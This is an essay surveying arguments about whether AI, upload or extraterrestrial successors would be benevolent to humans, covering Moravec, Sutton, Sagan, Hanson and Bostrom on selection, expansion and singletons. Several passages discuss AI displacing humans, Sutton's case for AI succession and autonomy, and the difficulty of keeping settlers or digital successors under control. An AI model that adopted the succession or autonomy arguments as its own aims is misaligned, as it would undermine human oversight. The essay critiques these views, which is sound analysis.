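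In *Robot* (1999), Moravec described how robots might displace people. He wrote that species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors, citing the exchange of mammals between the Americas. He argued that robot industries competing freely for matter, energy and space would drive prices beyond what humans could pay. He hoped that laws and taxes on those industries could support people in comfort, perhaps for a long while. His example is weak, since South America's large predators seem to have declined before many of their northern rivals arrived. But his mechanism doesn't depend on it, because people who can't afford food and land will lose them even if nobody wishes them harm.

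James Lovelock, the scientist known for arguing that living things help keep the Earth habitable, was more hopeful about humans. In *Novacene* (2019) he expected electronic beings to think about 10,000 times as fast as people and to regard people much as people regard plants. He thought a much hotter Earth would endanger these beings too, so they would want to keep the organic life that cools it, at least at first. This resembles Butler's argument from dependence, except that the machines would need climate control rather than repairs. It gives them more reason to keep forests and ocean algae than to keep people, who are currently warming the planet. Lovelock also valued the new beings for their own sake, because they could carry on understanding the universe.

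Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn from rewards, puts more weight on inevitability. In a 2023 talk on AI succession, he argued that people should prepare for it and not fear it. In a 2025 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, he gave as reasons that nobody can decide for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time. He allows that these agents might be enhanced humans instead of AI.

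Sutton also welcomes this outcome. In his 2026 talk *The future of AI*, he called AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe". According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton has also argued that granting autonomy to advanced AI may be desirable and even necessary. But his argument for inevitability is about who will hold power, and is no reason to expect them to use it well. Weapons, money and allies are also sources of power, and have often mattered more than intelligence.

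### The argument that only peaceful civilisations last

An argument from the search for extraterrestrial life offers more direct support for kind successors. The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague William Newman made it in a 1983 passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). They argued that civilisations that settle disputes by violence don't last long once their weapons can destroy them. The survivors must have learned to live with other groups in mutual respect, and almost every state and individual must share this restraint, since one exception could ruin everything. Only such societies would last long enough to settle much of the galaxy.

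Even a small yearly risk of self-destruction would eliminate most civilisations over long periods. A civilisation with a 1 per cent chance of destroying itself each year has about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need to cut the yearly risk to about one in 1.4 million.

Newman and Sagan (1978), in *Galactic Civilizations*, had already given a separate reason to expect restraint. A population that grows by 2 per cent a year multiplies about 20,000 times in 500 years. If settlers filled every habitable planet to the Earth's present density, they would then occupy a sphere about 160 light years in radius. After that, the edge of the sphere would have to move faster than light to make room for everyone. Any civilisation that lasts must therefore almost stop growing, whatever its biology or customs, and it would then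 have little need for new planets.

In their model, new colonists come only from the outermost worlds, because older worlds need their resources to support the people already there. Under their main assumptions, settlers from the nearest civilisation would reach Earth only if that civilisation lasted more than 30 million years. With no population growth, it would have to last 13 billion years, which is close to the age of the universe. They think civilisations more than a million years old are unlikely to be colonial powers. They also suggest that if civilisations outgrow warfare in their first 100,000 years or so, interstellar wars may never happen.

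Much of that peace would come from distance rather than good character. In the same model, the chance that two civilisations meet rises with the fourth power of how long they last, so civilisations that last a tenth as long are 10,000 times less likely to meet. But later simulations that include the movement of stars suggest that even fairly slow ships could settle the galaxy in less time than it has existed.

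### Why survival doesn't prove goodwill

A civilisation can avoid destroying itself through mutual respect, but it can also do so if one state conquers all the others and then polices everyone. A civilisation that survived that way would still be inclined towards conquest.

Even real restraint may not extend to outsiders, because selection against destroying oneself differs from selection against conquering others. Rival states with weapons of mass destruction hold back partly because they fear retaliation, and a weaker outsider can't retaliate. Since 1945, nuclear-armed states have avoided all-out war with one another, but several have invaded countries without nuclear weapons.

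Even if most surviving civilisations are peaceful, humans may be more likely to meet an aggressive one. Suppose 50 peaceful and 50 aggressive civilisations develop weapons that could destroy them. If 45 of the peaceful ones survive but only 5 of the aggressive ones do, nine-tenths of the survivors are peaceful. But if each peaceful survivor settles 10 star systems and each aggressive one settles 1,000, the aggressive ones hold 92 per cent of all settled systems.

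Settling other stars would weaken the filter too, because a war that ruined one planet would leave the others intact. Aggression could then return among the colonists without ending the civilisation. Newman and Sagan's argument requires restraint to last almost everywhere for millions of years. An article in Nautilus calls the assumption that a whole civilisation will behave alike the "monocultural fallacy". In *Xenology*, the scientist and novelist David Brin accuses Newman and Sagan of making excuses for extraterrestrials.

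The argument about growth is stronger because it rests on arithmetic, but it doesn't imply peace. A population that has reached its limit may stop growing, or it may take its neighbours' resources.

### The argument from expansion

Hanson reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by asking who would live at the edge of a settled region. He models settlers who travel in ships called seeds, grow a colony around a star or other source of materials, and send out more seeds. Colonists differ in their values, each colony decides for itself, and an empty system belongs to whoever gets there first. Colonists who move on sooner pull ahead, as do descendants who share their habits. Eventually, the only people at the edge are those who travel outwards as fast as they can sustain, whatever the first settlers wanted.

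Life at the front would be wasteful, because in the long run only one seed per colony survives on average to found a new one, however many the colony launches. If more survived, some of the colony's descendants could give up a little of that growth for extra speed and overtake the rest. Tough seeds are therefore very valuable. If the risk per light year is constant and only one seed in a trillion survives a journey, then one in a million would survive the same journey if seeds could travel twice as far on average before being destroyed, and one in a thousand if they could travel four times as far.

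A civilisation that expands faster can gain far more territory without fighting. In a simple case, two civilisations start 30 light years apart and spread through empty space, one twice as fast as the other. If the faster settlers can fly past occupied systems, the slower civilisation is first to reach only the stars within a sphere 20 light years in radius, and the faster one gets the rest.

The speed of light limits this advantage. If the two fronts move at 99 and 98 per cent of the speed of light, the slower civilisation gets a sphere nearly 1,500 light years in radius. It could also expand at full speed first and build good lives afterwards. In Hanson's model, large amounts of resources remain unused behind the front, so the fastest settlers need not use everything they reach.

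In Hanson's model, colonists also never conquer anyone, because whoever reaches a star system first keeps it. The model therefore gives no direct reason to expect expanding civilisations to attack an inhabited Earth. But selection for speed would remove any scruple that slowed settlers down, including a reluctance to disturb planets with simple life.

Hanson (2008) argues that the outcome depends on how strongly humanity's descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Genes coordinate within a body and people within a tribe, but both mostly compete on larger scales. If our descendants can't coordinate on those larger scales, selection will determine how they treat their surroundings.

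### How competition could remove what people value

Competition might do this without conquest or space travel. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) imagines that people become uploads, minds that run as software and can copy themselves. Uploads can also buy mental skills from one another. An upload that hires separate modules for arithmetic, language and personal decisions may work more cheaply than one that does everything itself. Uploads that kept their whole minds would then gradually lose out to their competitors. The result could be a rich, advanced economy with no conscious beings in it.

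In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers remain conscious, but those who spend all their time on dull tasks outcompete those who make time for humour, love, games and friendship. People enjoy these things because of tendencies that helped their ancestors reproduce, but those tendencies may not always be an advantage.

People can afford such pleasures today partly because they don't try to have as many children as possible and children take years to grow up, so the economy has been able to grow faster than the population. If an upload and its copies each made one copy a day, there would be about a billion of them after 30 days. No economy could grow that fast, so income per upload would fall until further copying was unaffordable. Uploads that spent anything on pleasure would then have less to spend on staying in business.

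Bostrom considers whether art and humour might survive as ways of showing off, as the peacock's tail did. He doubts it, because uploads could reproduce without sex and auditors could check their abilities directly. Much display is also worthless in itself, as when Kwakiutl chiefs on the northwest coast of America competed for prestige by destroying their own wealth.

A group can be outcompeted without dying out. Suppose people who value happiness and their rivals start with equal wealth, but the first group's wealth grows by 1 per cent a century and the rivals' by 2 per cent. After 50,000 years, the first group is about 145 times as rich as before, but holds less than 1 per cent of all wealth. Bostrom calls even this a disaster, because the rivals use resources that could have supported better lives. By that standard, successors could tolerate humans forever and still be a terrible loss.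 Someone who cares only that humans are left in peace might be satisfied, provided the rivals kept respecting humans' property.

Bostrom aims to weaken confidence that evolution leads to good outcomes, not to predict either scenario. He argues that the long record of progress on Earth is poor evidence that it does, because even if life died out early on 99.9 per cent of planets, anyone able to study the question would live on a planet where it survived.

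### Could coordination override selection?

People could try to prevent these outcomes by stopping the unwanted kinds of agent from appearing. Error-checking could make accidental mutations in software extremely rare, but minds would still change as they learned, and new combinations of modules could behave in unexpected ways. Some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure, so the first uploads would already vary in these preferences.

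Bostrom therefore thinks society would have to change which traits it rewards, for example by taxing outsourced minds and subsidising whole ones. A single country couldn't do this for long, because it would grow more slowly than rivals that didn't. Only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top, would have no outside competitors. It could be a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance or a moral code that everyone helped to enforce.

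As Bostrom acknowledges, a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Competition between states can do great damage, but it also lets people flee to another state and sometimes brings down tyrants. A singleton that made a serious mistake would have no rival to show that another approach worked better.

The singleton would also have to control settlers whom its messages might take thousands of years to reach. Bostrom proposes giving all settlers a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws and to pass that desire on, with stricter checks as technology improves. These checks would have to be extremely reliable. If each colony had a one-in-a-million chance of breaking away, the chance that at least one did so would be 18 per cent among 200,000 colonies and almost 100 per cent among ten million. If the number of new colonies doubled each generation, the risk per colony would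 have to fall by more than half each generation for the total risk from new colonies to fall.

Even a successful human singleton would protect people only from their own descendants. If other civilisations existed, it would be one local power among several, and Bostrom's argument against local control would apply to it too.

Sutton opposes centralised control based on fear and denies that humanity can act as one. He prefers what he calls decentralised cooperation, in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. But such cooperation lasts only while both sides gain from it, and Bostrom's scenarios involve agents with nothing left to offer.

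Something weaker than a singleton might be enough in some cases. Bostrom points out that uploads could fight over resources in mixed alliances, and those who valued happiness might bargain for a place on the winning side. If technology let allies commit themselves permanently, the other winners couldn't later turn on the uploads who valued happiness. He considers this riskier and more wasteful than coordinating from the start, since it may involve a war.

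### What contact with extraterrestrials might bring

Even a civilisation that had solved these problems could harm humans. In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) observed that many writers assume a single scenario that reflects their own hopes or fears. They considered a much wider range of scenarios, and the argument that old civilisations are peaceful does not cover most of them.

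| Effect on humans | How it could come about | Would a peaceful history make it less likely? |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | They share knowledge, or humans learn from detecting them | It might make sharing more likely |
| Little or none | They avoid humans or take no interest | No clear effect |
| Deliberate harm for their own gain | They want the Earth's resources | Yes, if their restraint extends to outsiders |
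| Deliberate harm for the sake of others | They judge humans a threat to other life | Not necessarily |
| Accidental harm | They bring a disease, a dangerous machine or harmful information | Only if it also made them careful |

Even a moral civilisation might attack humans out of concern for others, which is the hardest case for anyone who hopes that advanced beings will be moral. If it cared equally about all life, it might see how people have treated other species and decide to stop humans before they spread.

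### Distance, defence, coordination and copying

Distance affects how much selection can happen as well as who meets whom. *Space races*, a study of how fast civilisations could settle the universe, points out that Hanson's model assumes short journeys and therefore many generations, whereas settlers who travelled much farther on each journey would go through only a few. Crossing 100,000 light years takes 1,000 journeys of 100 light years or ten of 10,000. A 1 per cent advantage on each journey would multiply a trait's share relative to rivals by about 21,000 over 1,000 journeys, but by only 1.1 over ten.

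Whether attack is easier than defence depends partly on speed. A fleet that leaves from ten light years away at a tenth of the speed of light takes a century to arrive, and a target that sees the launch has 90 years to prepare. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, the warning falls to about five weeks, and each kilogram of the fleet strikes with the energy of 130 million tonnes of TNT. Even peaceful civilisations would have a reason to strike first if such an attack could destroy all of the target's settlements at once, but likely retaliation from surviving settlements would give them a reason not to.

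In a Nautilus essay, the philosopher Émile Torres applied similar reasoning to humanity's own descendants. Torres argued that settlers on distant worlds would evolve into different kinds of beings and live too far apart for one government to police, so colonising space could make annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls this picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive" and warns that such fears could delay or prevent a flourishing human future in space. The dispute is partly about coordination, since settlers who could make and check binding agreements would have less reason to fear one another.

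Digital successors would begin on the same planet as humans, so distance would protect nobody, and they could compete with humans for chips and energy from the start. They might also copy themselves in minutes, so selection could act on them quickly. But rules are much easier to enforce on one planet than across a galaxy, and Bostrom suggests that a singleton could postpone wide settlement until it had reliable ways to keep its settlers loyal. The argument that only peaceful civilisations last helps humans least here, because it applies to civilisations that have lived with dangerous weapons for a very long time, and a new AI would meet humans before it had passed any such test.
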